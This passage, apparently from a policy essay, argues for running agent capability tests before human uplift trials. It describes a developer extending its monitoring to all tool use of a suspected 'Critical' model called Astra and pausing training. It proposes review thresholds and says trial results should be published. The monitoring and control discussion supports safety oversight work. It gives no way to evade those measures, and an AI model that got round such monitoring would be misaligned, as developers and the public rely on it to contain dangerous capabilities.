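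Agent tests should come first because they are fast and can justify precautions before anyone is certain. Once OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical, it extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools, without waiting for a final verdict. It estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. It had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. A trial with novices would have contributed nothing to these decisions, which concerned a model that the public couldn't yet use.

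Human trials are more useful once a developer has chosen its safeguards. If novices with the released product do no better than novices without it, but reach professional level with the same model without safeguards, the safeguards are working on those tasks and the developer could justify wider access. If novices reach professional level despite the safeguards, the developer should tighten them. In both cases, the comparison with professionals helps to show how serious the risk is, but the comparison between the product with and without safeguards matters more.

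A developer should therefore act if assisted novices match professionals, but should not require that result before acting. If typical assisted novices can do what professionals do on hard, realistic tasks, the developer should assume that many more people can now carry out those attacks. If they can't, it still has to consider the few novices who succeeded, the experienced attackers whom AI makes faster, and the agents that need little human help. A practical rule would be to require a review when either the average assisted novice comes within the margin or the share who succeed could plausibly double the number of capable attackers. The second condition requires an estimate of how many people would be willing to attack, which the developer should publish so that others can challenge it.

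Outsiders also need to see the trial results. For commercial or security reasons, researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees. Some secrecy is necessary, because a detailed account of how novices succeeded could help attackers. But a developer can publish every group's success rate, the margin, the date and the model version without revealing the tasks. If it reports only that novices remain below professional level, outsiders cannot tell whether 3% of the novices succeeded or none did.
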